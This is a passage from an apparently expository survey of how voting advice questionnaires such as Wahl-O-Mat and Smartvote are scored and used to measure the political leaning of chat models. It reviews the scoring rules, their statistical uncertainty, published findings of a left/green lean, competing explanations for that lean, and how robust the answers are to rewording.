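These rules all assume that the best party is the nearest one. *Response Scales in Voting Advice Applications* (Rosema and Louwerse, 2016) discusses directional theory as the main alternative. This theory holds that many issues have only two sides. For example, a town either builds a road or doesn't, so someone who "strongly" agrees with building it wants the same road as someone who agrees. The Austrian site Wahlkabine applies this idea by multiplying the user's answer by the party's, so that two answers on the same side add to the score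 and opposite answers subtract from it (wahlkabine.at, 2024). The example model would get 4 points with party L, 0 with party C and −2 with party R. On the real site, parties must answer yes or no, so no party could answer as party C does.

*A normative set of criteria to increase political competence*, a paper on how to judge sites that match voters with parties, describes the general form of most of their scoring rules. A table assigns a value to each possible pair of answers, and the score is the weighted sum of those values. The paper criticizes the sites' makers, who choose the table in advance, for rarely checking whether it reflects how voters themselves compare parties.

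### Neutral answers, refusals and dropped statements

A model that answers "neutral" to everything gets the same scores as one that refuses everything, if the researcher codes refusals as neutral. The table shows these scores as agreement with parties L, C and R, in that order. The last column is for the original model, if its 0 on the speed limit was really a refusal and the researcher drops it.

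| Rule | Original model | Always neutral | Original model, speed limit dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 80%, 20%, 20% | 0%, 100%, 0% | 100%, 0%, 25% |
| City-block | 90%, 60%, 30% | 50%, 100%, 50% | 100%, 50%, 25% |
| Squared distance | 95%, 80%, 35% | 75%, 100%, 75% | 100%, 75%, 25% |

All three rules score a model that has taken no position as a perfect match for party C. With squared distance, the model also gets 75% agreement with both L and R, although those parties oppose each other on four statements out of five. A reader who saw only one of those 75% figures would take it for a strong match. Wahlkabine's product rule gives the same model zero points with every party, which describes the model better.

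Most models refuse some statements and answer others. Suppose a model refuses a share *r* of them and has an agreement of *s* with some party on the rest. If the party never answers "neutral" and the researcher codes refusals as neutral, the city-block score is

(1 − *r*) × *s* + *r* × 50%.

Suppose a model refuses 80% of the statements and takes firm positions on the rest, agreeing with a left-wing party on 90% of those and with a right-wing party on 10%. City-block distance gives scores of 58% and 42%, which suggests a mild lean. Squared distance, which counts each refusal as 75% agreement, gives 78% and 62%, so the model appears to agree fairly well with both parties. If the researcher drops the refusals, the scores become 90% and 10%, and the model looks strongly partisan based on seven or eight statements out of 38.

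These figures are all calculated correctly, but they measure different things. Dropping refusals measures the direction of the positions the model takes. Coding them as neutral mixes that direction with the model's willingness to answer, so a model can appear to move towards the centre after an update that only made it refuse more. It also raises the model's agreement with parties that often answer "neutral". Dropping refusals is closer to the official Wahl-O-Mat rule, in which a user who has no answer skips the statement, but when a study compares several models, each score is then based on a different set of statements. It would be fairer to report the refusal rate separately and recalculate the scores on the statements that all the models answered, though few may remain.

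### Placing a model on axes

Many sites also place respondents on one or more axes. The traditional method is to decide beforehand which statements belong to each axis and which answer points in which direction, then average the scores. Smartvote does this for its "smartspider", a chart with eight axes such as "liberal economy". According to smartvote, whichever of "yes" or "no" fits an axis's goal earns 100 points, and the other earns 0.

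Respondents with different answers can get the same average. Someone who supports the minimum wage and opposes the wealth tax scores in the middle of the economic axis, as does someone who is neutral on both. In *Spatial models in voting advice applications*, Otjes and Louwerse (2014) compared a family of "electoral compasses" that used the same two axes in very different countries, including semi-authoritarian ones. They concluded that one two-axis model did not suit all of those countries.

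Faulborn and colleagues use a directional score that needs no parties, only their left-wing and right-wing labels for the statements. For each of the two groups of statements, they take the share of replies that agree and subtract the share that disagree:

bias = (*A* − *D*) / (*A* + *D* + *N*),

where *A*, *D* and *N* are the numbers of agreeing, disagreeing and neutral replies. The overall score is half of the right bias minus the left bias. It runs from −1 (left) to 1 (right), and they calculate it separately for economic and cultural statements. Neutral replies stay in the denominator and pull the score towards zero, while replies that the classifier marks as unrelated to the statement drop out.

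In the example, agreeing with the minimum wage, the wealth tax or the speed limit is left-wing, and agreeing with longer prison sentences is right-wing. This calculation leaves out Ukraine for now. The model agrees with two of the three left-wing statements and is neutral on the third, so its left bias is 0.67. It disagrees with the only right-wing statement, so its right bias is −1. The overall score is (−1 − 0.67)/2, or −0.83.

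Unlike party percentages, this score cancels out a habit of agreeing. A model that agrees with everything has a bias of 1 on both sides and an overall score of 0. But the score depends on how the researcher labels each statement. Party L and party R both support aid to Ukraine, so either label is arguable. The model scores −0.88 if the researcher labels that statement left-wing and −0.33 if right-wing. One label matters far less among the 89 statements that Faulborn and colleagues used, but a consistent tendency to label statements one way would not average out. A score of 0 is also ambiguous, since it can come from neutral replies, from agreeing with everything or from an even mixture of left-wing and right-wing positions.

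Instead of choosing the axes, a researcher can derive them from politicians' answers. The usual technique is principal component analysis. Each politician's answers to 75 questions form a point in a space with 75 dimensions, which nobody can draw. The analysis finds the direction in which the points are most spread out and makes it the first axis. The second axis is the direction at right angles to the first that captures the most of the remaining spread. A respondent's position on an axis is a weighted sum,

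position = Σ *a*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *m*ᵢ),

where *m*ᵢ is the politicians' average answer to question *i* and *a*ᵢ is the weight that the analysis gives the question on that axis. If politicians who agree with one statement tend to agree with another, the two get similar weights.

For parties L, C and R, the first axis gives a weight of 0.5 to the minimum wage, the wealth tax and the speed limit, −0.5 to longer sentences and 0 to Ukraine. Party L is at 2, party C at 0 and party R at −2. This axis accounts for 92% of the variation in the parties' answers. The second axis consists only of the Ukraine question, on which party C differs from the other two. The researcher then places the model on these axes by applying the same weights to its answers. The model scores 1.5 on the first axis, three-quarters of the way from C to L.

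This procedure, called projection, assumes that the model's opinions are related to one another in the same way as the politicians' are. A position of 1.5 implies fairly strong support for the speed limit, but the model was neutral on it, and the map does not show this difference. Little information is lost here, but real questionnaires can lose much more. *Recommender Systems for Democracy* (Berdoz, Brunner and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of 4,983 candidates and 485,838 voters who used Smartvote in 2023. The first three axes captured more than half of the variation among candidates but only about 30% among voters, whose opinions follow party lines less closely. A researcher who projects a chat model should check how well its position on the map predicts its actual answers.

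The axis labels on such maps are also open to question. smartvote's *Methodenbeschreibung* (2026) for its candidate map says that its makers name the axes afterwards, by subjective judgement, and that other names would be possible. It describes the vertical axis, "liberal" to "conservative", as much more of a mixture than the horizontal one. The September 2026 version fits a curve to each question, giving the probability of agreement at every point on the map, and moves the candidates until their positions best explain their answers. In January, smartvote (2026) still described a different technique, related to principal component analysis. A model's coordinates may differ between two editions of the map because the questions, the candidates or the method changed.

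### What the choice of rule does to voters' results

In *The design effects of voting advice applications*, Louwerse and Rosema (2014) tested these choices on real voters' answers to StemWijzer, recalculating the advice with other distance formulas and spatial models. A majority of users would have received different advice under another spatial model. How often each party came first also depended strongly on the method. In their later paper, Rosema and Louwerse report that switching to the method of Kieskompas, a Dutch site that places users on two axes, was enough to change the recommendation for most users.

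That later study looks at the number of answer options. It uses data from De Stem Van, a site for the 2014 Dutch local elections on which users and parties answered by moving a slider, recorded as a number from 0 to 100. In each of three municipalities, the researchers obtained 2,500 randomly selected users' answers to 25 or 26 statements. They excluded people who had pushed the slider to an extreme nearly every time, which left 7,318 users. They then grouped the slider positions into scales with fewer options, for both users and parties, and recalculated each user's best match by Euclidean distance.

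| Answer options | Users with the same best match as on the 101-point scale | Correlation of party scores with the 101-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 89% | 0.99 |
| 5 | 73% | 0.95 |
| 3 | 64% | 0.83 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.61 |

Grouping answers into five options hardly changed the scores as a whole, but it gave more than a quarter of users a different top party. The two-option and three-option versions produced the same top party for only 54% of users. City-block distance produced similar results. Users who gave extreme answers were less affected, because grouping barely moves a "0" or a "100".

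Rosema and Louwerse measured only the loss of detail. They had no data on how people would have answered if the site had offered only two or three options, so the full effect of scale length could be larger. Chat models may also reply differently when the neutral option is removed. A study that allows only "for" and "against" and one that uses Wahl-O-Mat's three options could therefore name different top parties for the same model, even if neither made a mistake. Rosema and Louwerse advise sites to present a short list of parties rather than a single best match, which would also be a sensible way to report results for models.

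Berdoz and colleagues show which parties gain from each rule. For every Smartvote user in their data, they recalculated the candidate ranking under each rule, took as many of the top candidates as the canton has seats, and calculated each party's share of them.

| Party | Users who prefer it | Euclidean | City-block | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Democrats (left) | 27.6% | 14.8% | 16.7% | 18.8% |
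| Greens (left) | 14.3% | 12.3% | 14.2% | 16.5% |
| The Centre | 11.0% | 21.9% | 19.7% | 16.1% |
| Swiss People's Party (right) | 9.8% | 6.4% | 7.3% | 8.3% |

The Centre gets the most recommendations under the Euclidean rule and loses about a quarter of them under exact match, while both the left and the right gain. Party C has the same advantage in the invented example. It comes from mild answers rather than from centrist policies as such. When the researchers softened all the answers of one party's candidates, for instance from "yes" to "rather yes", the party's share of recommendations rose by an average of 207% under the Euclidean rule and 46% under city-block distance, but fell by 36% under exact match. Other things also affect the shares, including how many candidates a party puts up, so comparing across a row is more informative than comparing down a column.

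These results suggest that, for a chat model that "leans left", the scoring rule is unlikely to move a right-wing party ahead of a left-wing one, since both usually give firm answers. The rule has a much larger effect on the gap between either one and a centrist party.

### How much a lead of a few points means

A model's percentages with different parties are not independent evidence, because they all come from the same answers. On a statement where L and R take opposite sides, their city-block scores always add up to 100%. If the model agrees with the statement, one party gets 100% and the other 0%, and if it is neutral, each gets 50%. In the example, L and R oppose each other on four statements, and the model agrees with both on Ukraine. Their overall percentages therefore add up to 120% however the model answers the other four, so a 90% match with L always means a 30% match with R.

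Similar parties, by contrast, get similar scores. If two parties give opposite answers on four of 38 statements and identical answers on the rest, their scores can differ by at most 10.5 percentage points. A model might match one party on 31 statements (82%) and the other on 30 (79%), a difference of one answer. Both percentages are high because the parties agree with each other on most statements.

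A percentage score means little without a comparison. Under city-block distance, a model that picked among three answers at random would average 50% agreement with a party that never answers "neutral" and 67% with a party that always does. Under squared distance, the averages would be 58% and 83%. A score of 60% may therefore be better or worse than chance, depending on the party and the distance measure.

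The small number of statements also makes the score uncertain. Suppose the 38 statements are a random draw from all those the designers could reasonably have used, and a model gives the same answer as a party on 60% of the 38. The standard error, the typical distance between a result from 38 statements and the result from the complete set, is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 38), or about 8 percentage points. A 95% interval runs from roughly 44% to 76%. Reducing the standard error to 2 points would take 600 statements.

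The standard error of a lead has to be calculated from the difference between the two parties on each statement, because both scores depend on the same user's answers. In the bpb's published example, without the double weights, the user agrees 62.5% with party 3 and 54.2% with party 2, a lead of 8.3 points over 36 answered statements. Party 3 is closer to the user on 12 statements, party 2 is closer on 7, and they are level on 17. The differences have a standard deviation of 0.60, so the standard error of the lead is 0.60/√36, or 10 points, which is larger than the lead. If we drew 36 statements from this set at random, allowing repeats, and did so thousands of times (bootstrapping), party 2 would come out ahead in roughly one draw in five.

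Party 3's lead over party 1 is much more certain, at 25 points with a standard error of 8.6 (95% interval 8 to 42). A single questionnaire can therefore often show which side of politics a respondent is closer to, but seldom which of two neighbouring parties is closer.

These figures are only a guide, because designers choose statements that divide the parties and cover many topics rather than drawing them at random. Some statements also overlap. Berdoz and colleagues found clusters of Smartvote questions on which voters' answers correlated at about 0.8, so a 75-question questionnaire contains fewer than 75 independent pieces of information.

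Repeating the same statements to a model does not reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of statements. Faulborn and colleagues collected about 8,000 replies per model, using 30 prompt versions and three runs of each, but these covered only 89 statements. They calculated 95% intervals by bootstrapping with 10,000 draws. Such intervals include the uncertainty from the choice of statements only if each draw selects whole statements, together with all the replies to them. Drawing individual replies would treat 90 replies to one statement about a strong leader as replies to 90 separate statements, making the interval too narrow.

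## What the studies have reported about political leaning

Nearly every study that has given a voting advice questionnaire to a chat model has found the closest match with green, left-wing or social democratic parties and the poorest match with the far right. In the German studies, the closest and poorest matches are usually 30 to 70 percentage points apart, a gap too large to be explained by the choice of 38 statements. The studies differ more on how strong the lean is, and they give competing explanations for it.

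### ChatGPT and the first open models

Within weeks of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte (2023) gave it the Political Compass Test, the Wahl-O-Mat for the 2021 German federal election and the StemWijzer for the Dutch election of the same year. They used 130 different statements in 630 prompts, which *The political ideology of conversational AI* describes as 630 political statements. ChatGPT answered each of the 100 statements from the Wahl-O-Mat and the Political Compass Test six times, with changes in order, wording or language.

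By Wahl-O-Mat's own formula, ChatGPT agreed 72.4% with the Greens, 67.1% with the Left, 64.5% with the Social Democrats (SPD), 55.3% with both the Christian Democrats and the liberal FDP, and 38.2% with the AfD. On StemWijzer, the Dutch questionnaire, it agreed most with the green party GroenLinks (47%), followed by the Socialist Party and the Labour Party (40% each). StemWijzer gives no credit for answers that are close but don't match, so the lower Dutch percentages don't show a weaker lean. A master's student got a similar left-liberal result from StemWijzer at about the same time, according to Leiden University's *ChatGPT has left-wing bias in Stemwijzer voting advice application* (2023).

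The Greens came first, or tied for first with the Left, in all six German runs, but their lead over the AfD varied widely. It was 34 points in the main run, 21 in a repeat with the same questions, and 47 in a run that changed the formality of the prompt. A single run was enough to show the direction of the lean but not to estimate its size.

Rettenberger and colleagues tested open models, which anyone can download and test again. On the 38 Wahl-O-Mat statements for the 2024 European election, their largest recent model, Llama 3 70B (70 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts), agreed 88.2% with the Greens and 21.1% with the AfD in German. In English, the figures were 86.8% and 17.1%. The smaller models' scores differed less between parties. In German, neither Llama 2 7B nor Mistral 7B exceeded 75% agreement with any party. In English, Mistral never disagreed with a statement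 and scored between 60% and 70% with most parties, while Llama 2 7B answered "neutral" so consistently that Wahl-O-Mat could not produce a result.

Both teams also converted agreement into votes or seats, a method that can make even an indifferent respondent appear to favour some parties. Hartmann and colleagues divided each party's score by the sum of all six scores and compared the result with the election. On this measure, ChatGPT's support for the Left was 13.7 points higher than German voters'. But the Left had won only about 5% of the votes cast for these parties. A respondent who agreed equally with all six would give each of them 16.7%, and so appear to favour the Left by 11.4 points. Rettenberger and colleagues divided the European Parliament's 720 seats in a similar way and gave 280 to the Green group. Five of the 14 parties in their comparison belong to that group, so a respondent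 who agreed equally with all 14 would have given it 257.

In *Llama meets EU*, Chalkidis and Brandl (2024) gave Llama 2 Chat 13B the 22 statements from the 2019 edition of the European site EU and I, and the model declined to give an opinion on any of them. The researchers then found three prompts that got round its refusals and pooled the answers. Rather than ranking parties, they charted the model's position under seven headings, such as environmental protection, European integration and immigration restrictions.

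Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2024) used a larger set of statements and found a lean in the same direction as the German studies. For *GermanPartiesQA*, they collected 418 statements from 11 editions of Wahl-O-Mat, ten for state elections and one for a federal election, and put each statement ten times to six commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere. All six leaned towards the left and the Greens, though less strongly than ChatGPT did in Hartmann and colleagues' study. Part of that difference may come from coding, because Batzner and colleagues recorded refusals and balanced replies as "neutral", which pulls most party scores towards 50%.

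### Three tests of the 2025 German questionnaire

Three teams used the Wahl-O-Mat for the February 2025 federal election. They tested different models with the same 38 statements, so any tilt in the statements would appear in all three sets of results.

Dormuth and colleagues tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 and a model they call DeepSeek R1, which is actually a version of Meta's Llama 70B that DeepSeek trained further on R1's output. They used the official formula and also asked the models which statements should count double. Kurtulus and Kruspe (2025), in *Political Bias in Large Language Models*, tested DeepSeek's chat model, xAI's Grok 3 mini and "ChatGPT", which was GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model by then. They asked every question 100 times, counted only exact matches and treated refusals as mismatches.

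| Model | Scoring | Greens | SPD | Left | CDU/CSU | AfD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (Dormuth and colleagues) | Wahl-O-Mat | 80% | 75% | 81% | 48% | 27% |
| DeepSeek V3 (Dormuth and colleagues) | Wahl-O-Mat | 85% | 86% | 78% | 45% | 25% |
| Llama 70B trained on R1 (Dormuth and colleagues) | Wahl-O-Mat | 74% | 68% | 70% | 49% | 32% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, German (Kurtulus and Kruspe) | Exact match | 84% | 76% | 66% | 45% | 26% |
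| GPT-3.5 Turbo, English (Kurtulus and Kruspe) | Exact match | 58% | 55% | 58% | 26% | 11% |
| DeepSeek, German (Kurtulus and Kruspe) | Exact match | 63% | 71% | 61% | 50% | 26% |
| DeepSeek, English (Kurtulus and Kruspe) | Exact match | 39% | 42% | 37% | 24% | 11% |
| Grok 3 mini, English (Kurtulus and Kruspe) | Exact match | 66% | 63% | not stated | 37% | 11% |

In every row, the AfD comes last and the CDU/CSU scores far below the Greens and the SPD. The Greens, the SPD or the Left ranks first, usually by a few points, which means little with 38 statements. The order was also unclear after repeated runs. GPT-4o's agreement with the Left had a standard deviation of 11.8 points over five runs, compared with 1.7 for the SPD.

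Dormuth and colleagues' figures also depend on how they got the models to answer. GPT-4o took positions after the researchers told it to "clear memory", and sometimes only after they asked it to behave like a human. DeepSeek V3 said it was neutral because it was an AI, until they told it to assume the role of a voter. Its 86% agreement with the SPD may therefore reflect the kind of voter it was portraying.

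Kurtulus and Kruspe's results in English and German show how the effect of a scoring rule can be mistaken for a political leaning. When they switched from English to German, GPT-3.5's agreement rose by 26 points with the Greens and by 15 with the AfD. A shift to the left or the right would hardly bring a model closer to both parties. Kurtulus and Kruspe suspect that German wording anchors the models in the German debate. A simpler explanation is that the models answered "neutral" less often, which raises agreement with parties on both sides under exact-match scoring.

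Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025), in *Large Means Left*, ran the third test, on seven open models in German and English. They wanted a single number for each model, so they placed the five main parties of the new Bundestag at equal distances in seating order: the Left at −1, the SPD at −0.5, the Greens at 0, the CDU/CSU at 0.5 and the AfD at 1. They then gave each party seats according to the model's agreement with it, and averaged the positions:

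θ = Σ *p*ᵢ*n*ᵢ / Σ *n*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is a party's position and *n*ᵢ its number of seats. The models averaged 13.5% to the left in German and 15.0% in English.

The formula makes these percentages look small. A model that agreed completely with the Left, the SPD and the Greens, and on nothing with the other two parties, would score only 50%. Dormuth and colleagues' average results would score about 20% under the same formula. The seating order also puts the Greens in the exact centre, so agreement with them pulls the score towards zero, although other studies count it as evidence of a left lean. Exler and colleagues point out that the real Bundestag scores 37% to the right, but each voter chose one party, while a model's agreement is spread over all five. The comparison also lacks a score based on voters' own questionnaire answers.

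Language again affected whether models took a side more than which side they took. One of the seven models, S1, answered "neutral" 21 times in German and never in English. DeepSeek R1 gave more neutral answers in English, as did the Llama 2 models tested by Rettenberger and colleagues. Neutral answers bring all the party scores closer together and so push θ towards zero, whatever the model's other answers are. The lower average θ in German could therefore have arisen without any difference in opinion, though Exler and colleagues think the change reflects a political preference that depends on the language.

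### Differences by country, issue and task

Which party a model is nearest to depends partly on which parties a country has. Hartmann and colleagues' maps place ChatGPT fairly close to the liberals in Germany but further from those in the Netherlands. In Denmark, researchers tested versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen in February and March 2026 on statements from Danish candidate tests. *Researchers* (2026), a University of Copenhagen press release, reports that all the models placed at or left of the centre, near the Social Democrats and the green party The Alternative. The Danish Social Democrats have long supported strict immigration rules, so a match with them differs from a match with the German SPD, even though both parties count as centre-left.

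The lean also varies by issue. Ceron and colleagues found that models leaned left on the environment and right on law and order. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that in political conversations, Grok took conservative positions on security and national strength and liberal ones on social justice. Its net lean was moderate, although few of its individual answers were. Kurtulus and Kruspe single out abortion, on which all three of their models were closer to the American debate than to German parties or public opinion.

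Researchers do not seem to have published party scores yet for models released in the second half of 2026. The newest studies, which test what chatbots say when a voter asks for a recommendation, show a different pattern. Atkinson and Saproza compared Gemini 3 Flash's advice to German survey respondents with a standard formula that matches voters to the nearest party and weights the issues they care about. Gemini recommended the AfD about 1.5 times as often as the formula did, and hardly ever recommended the Left or the BSW, a newer party that split from it. Before the Spanish general election, chatbots mostly avoided naming a party, and Grok and ChatGPT were the most likely to express a preference, according to Catalan News' *AI chatbots avoid recommending a party ahead of Spanish general election* (2026).

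The Danish team tested both the models' own answers and their voting advice. To test the advice, they created fictional voters from real candidates' answers and asked chatbots to recommend a party to each. The chatbots favoured the Red–Green Alliance on the far left, the Moderates in the centre and Liberal Alliance on the economic right. Some never ranked the Conservatives or Venstre, two established right-wing parties, first. We could not have predicted these recommendations from the finding that the models' own answers resemble those of the Social Democrats.

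### Tuning and training text

Hartmann and colleagues suggested that ChatGPT's lean could come from the web text it learned from, the people who wrote and ranked example answers for it, or the filters OpenAI added against harmful content. The best available test of whether instruction tuning changes the score is to compare a base model, which has not yet been tuned, with its tuned version, because the two have the same size, developer and original training text.

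Faulborn and colleagues compared four base models from the Falcon, Llama 2 and Mistral families with their tuned versions. They also tested a larger tuned Falcon model, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, for a total of 11 models and 88,110 replies. In all three families, the base models scored close to zero, and the tuned models scored well to the left of them on both economic and cultural questions. No model scored clearly on the right, and the most left-leaning models were only about halfway to the left end of the scale.

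The scores for base models are hard to interpret. The base version of Llama 2 7B scored as moderately left-wing with one introduction to the statements and strongly right-wing with another. Base models have not learned to answer questions, and Faulborn and colleagues had to discard many of the models' replies. A score near zero can be the average of inconsistent answers. Tuning may have given the models a lean they did not have, or it may have taught them to answer well enough for an existing lean to show. I think both are likely to some degree, but the study's design cannot separate them.

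*The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024) gave 11 political tests to 24 conversational models. Some had been tuned only on example answers, and others also by reinforcement learning, in which the model is rewarded for replies that people or another model rate highly. The study cannot show which part of tuning affects the results, because models from different developers also differ in many other ways. A developer could find out by saving a copy of one model after each stage of tuning and giving every copy the same questionnaire.

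Experiments that train a model on new text give firmer evidence about what later training can do. Chalkidis and Brandl trained separate copies of the same Llama 2 model on speeches by members of five groups in the European Parliament. Each copy's answers moved towards the group whose speeches it was trained on. The training worked best for the Greens, the Left and the far-right group, and less well for the centre-right and social democratic groups, whose members hold more varied opinions. The copies often picked an option that contradicted their own explanation, so the researchers also coded the explanations by hand. Because all the copies started from the same model, the speeches must have caused the differences between them. The result shows that further training can move a model towards groups across the political spectrum, but it doesn't establish that the developers' own tuning data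 were left-wing.

The effect of the original training text is harder to study. Rettenberger and colleagues and Exler and colleagues both suspect that this text is a source of the lean, but neither team varied it. If it alone produced the lean, we would expect base models to lean left too, but the ones Faulborn and colleagues tested did not do so reliably. Those models' scores were unstable, so this is only weak evidence against the explanation. Kurtulus and Kruspe attribute the abortion result to English-language training text and to tuning based on American norms, but they cannot separate the two effects with their data.

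Chalkidis and Brandl have some indirect evidence on what Llama 2 had learned about each side. When they named a party and asked for its position, the model was right 81.3% of the time for parties in the Green group and 47.6% for those in the centre-right group. The gap remained, at 90.5% against 59.1%, when the prompt replaced the party's name with the party's own justification. The two researchers, coding German parties by hand, were also more accurate for the Greens (90%) than for the CDU (75%). The positions of centre-right parties may therefore simply be harder to infer, rather than the model having read more about the Greens. A proper test would train two models from scratch on different text and then tune them identically, which would be expensive.

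### How much the Political Compass Test adds

In Faulborn and colleagues' data, the PCT made GPT-3.5 look more left-wing than the World Values Survey did. It also exaggerated the cultural lean of both Mistral models and of the base version of Llama 2 13B. The choice of questionnaire made little difference for GPT-4 and the larger Falcon model. The two questionnaires ranked the models in similar order, with a Kendall's tau of 0.71 on economic questions and 0.6 on cultural ones, where 1 means identical order.

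Early reports about ChatGPT relied heavily on the PCT. According to Röttger and colleagues, Hartmann and colleagues placed ChatGPT at about −7 on the economic axis and −5 on the social axis, which both run from −10 to 10. Faulborn and colleagues' comparison suggests that such positions were probably too extreme, although the direction was right.

Faulborn and colleagues give an example of the questionnaires disagreeing. GPT-3.5 agreed with the PCT statement that people who refuse available work should not expect society's support, which counts as right-wing. It also agreed with the World Values Survey statement that government should do more to ensure that everyone is provided for, which counts as left-wing. Faulborn and colleagues attribute the difference to how the statements are framed, but acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever its content, would explain both answers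 just as well. In this example, the PCT produced the more right-wing answer.

The choice of questionnaire does not explain every difference between studies. *Is GPT-4 Less Politically Biased than GPT-3.5?* (2024) found both models on the libertarian left of the PCT, whereas Faulborn and colleagues found GPT-4 near the centre on the same test. Faulborn and colleagues used mostly free-text prompts, which allowed GPT-4 to stay neutral, so its central position may largely reflect answers that avoided taking a side.

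### Model size

In Exler and colleagues' results, larger models scored further left. The three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters averaged 9% to the left, the two with 32 billion averaged 14%, and the two with 70 billion averaged 22%. Rettenberger and colleagues found the same tendency a year earlier, with some of the same models. Faulborn and colleagues did not find this tendency in their results. Their tuned Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters scored close to the one with 7 billion, and the Falcon model with 40 billion scored close to the smaller Falcon model.

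The size effect may arise partly because larger models answer more firmly. If a small model held the same positions as a large one but answered "neutral" to a random half of the statements, it would appear to lean half as strongly toward one party over another, assuming neither party ever answers "neutral".

*Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) supports this explanation with a different method. The study gave models the PCT in 300 prompt configurations, designed so that a model reacting only to the format would score near the centre. Larger tuned models mostly scored as left-libertarian. According to the study, scores close to the centre mainly indicate a weak political signal, so the left-libertarian tendency appears in models that respond reliably to the content of the statements.

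The effect of a model's size is also hard to separate from the effect of its age. Batzner and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Cohere's Command R+ leaned further left than their predecessors, but the newer models differed in training as well as in capability. Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B are the same size, yet in Rettenberger and colleagues' English test the older model was mostly neutral and the newer one was never neutral. Exler and colleagues found that Llama 3 models were on average 3 points further left than Llama 2 models of similar size. Researchers could test the size explanation properly by comparing small and large models of the same generation, using only statements on which both took a side.

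### The developer's country and politics

Some researchers have argued that models reflect the ideology of those who make them. Exler and colleagues rejected a version of this idea after comparing a Chinese model, DeepSeek R1, with S1, which they counted as American. S1 scored 1.8 points further left. One pair of models can't support a conclusion about two countries, and this pair was unsuitable because S1's American developers built it by training Qwen2.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on a small set of extra examples.

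DeepSeek V3 is a better case because DeepSeek trained it from scratch, mainly on Chinese and English text. In Dormuth and colleagues' test, it was about as close to the Greens and as far from the AfD as GPT-4o was. Kurtulus and Kruspe cite a study in which most of 43 models from the United States, Europe, Asia and the Middle East leaned left on American questions. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) found no effect of national origin among 66 models on Smartvote. So Chinese and American models give similar answers on the issues that divide Western parties.

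That does not refute other researchers' claim, as Barmettler summarises it, that Chinese models favour centralised governance and Western models favour liberal democratic values. A questionnaire about rents, pensions and motorway speed limits hardly tests for this difference. Dormuth and colleagues mention an evaluation in which DeepSeek R1 subtly promoted authoritarianism by stressing stability. A model could do that and still match the German Greens on 30 of 38 statements.

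Grok is a more direct test because xAI's leaders said they wanted to make it less "woke". In Kurtulus and Kruspe's 2025 results, Grok 3 mini still matched the Greens best and the AfD worst, although in English it was closer to the CDU/CSU than the other two models were. *Die meisten KI geben fundierte und ausgewogene Politikempfehlungen* (Fratzscher, 2026) asked five chatbots which party would govern most successfully in Germany and in the state of Saxony-Anhalt. SuperGrok, the subscription version of Grok, chose the AfD on nearly half of the economic and social indicators and relied mostly on the party's own material. The other four gave very different assessments.

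Fratzscher takes this as a sign of deliberate distortion. xAI's stated aims make that plausible, but the answers alone cannot prove it. A preference for AfD sources could come from tuning, hidden instructions or the way the chatbot searches the web. The two Grok results also come from different versions and different tasks, so we can't tell whether the model moved to the right. Giving SuperGrok the Wahl-O-Mat with web search switched off would show whether a party questionnaire still places it near the Greens.

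## Whether the answer survives rewording

When a study reports that a model matched the Greens on 30 of 38 statements, readers assume that a slightly different prompt would have produced much the same answers. Researchers test this by changing the prompt in ways that should either keep the answer the same or reverse it. Overall scores are usually fairly consistent across these changes, but answers to single statements are less so, and reversing a statement causes the most inconsistency.

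### Seven ways to vary a question

The collection by Ceron and colleagues includes the German statement "Air traffic is to be taxed more heavily." To test whether a model's answer to it is stable, a researcher can vary the following.

| What changes | Example | What a consistent model does |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (repeated sampling) | The same prompt, sent 30 times | Gives the same answer |
| Wording of the instruction | "What is your view" becomes "What is your opinion" | Gives the same answer |
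| Paraphrase of the statement | "Taxes on air travel should go up." | Gives the same answer |
| Order of the options | "Disagree or agree" replaces "agree or disagree" | Gives the same answer |
| Negation | "Air traffic is not to be taxed more heavily." | Gives the opposite answer |
| Semantic opposite | "Air traffic is to be taxed less heavily." | Usually gives the opposite answer |
| Language | The German original replaces the English translation | Gives the same answer |

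The semantic opposite is the least strict of these tests, because someone who wants to leave the tax as it is could reject both "more heavily" and "less heavily" without contradicting themselves. Hints about who is asking can also change answers, but unlike the changes in the table, they give the model new information.

The easiest test is to ask the same questions repeatedly. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave each of 26 models the Political Compass Test ten times, with the same prompt and a temperature of 0.7. On axes that run from −10 to 10, Claude Sonnet 4's position varied by less than 0.1 points, GPT-5's by about 0.3, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by about 1.

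However, a model that gives the same answer every time a prompt is repeated may still change its answer when the prompt is reworded. *Navigating the digital spectrum* calculated how the scores of the larger Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models would vary at different temperatures. As the temperature fell, scores varied less between repeats but more with small changes to the prompt, and the total variation stayed roughly the same. At a temperature of zero, a model with a 52% probability of answering "agree" will always agree, and it will always disagree if a new wording lowers that probability to 48%. Repeating either prompt would suggest a firm opinion. Kamal, Prakash and colleagues, in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, likewise found that generation settings such as temperature barely affected scores, while the phrasing of the prompt could change them significantly.

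The order of the options can affect the answer because a model may favour a place in the list or a particular letter. *Navigating the digital spectrum* separates these effects by reversing the answers, the letters, both or neither, then averages the results to cancel them out. After this correction, the smallest Gemma model's most probable answer was on the libertarian-left side for 50% of the statements, the same as a model that ignored their content would score. For the largest Gemma model, the figure was about 70%.

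The same study gave the test in 14 languages, and changing the language often shifted a model's position by 0.5 to 0.8 points, a small amount on a 20-point axis. In the German test by Exler and colleagues, translating the statements into English seemed to encourage definite answers and strengthen the measured lean.

### Ten ways to ask for an opinion

The best-known paraphrase experiment, from 2024, tested two models that are now outdated. Röttger and colleagues wrote ten versions of the question that introduces each statement of the Political Compass Test, such as "What is your view on the following proposition" and "How do you perceive the following proposition". They kept the statements, answer options and forced-choice instruction the same and set the temperature to zero.

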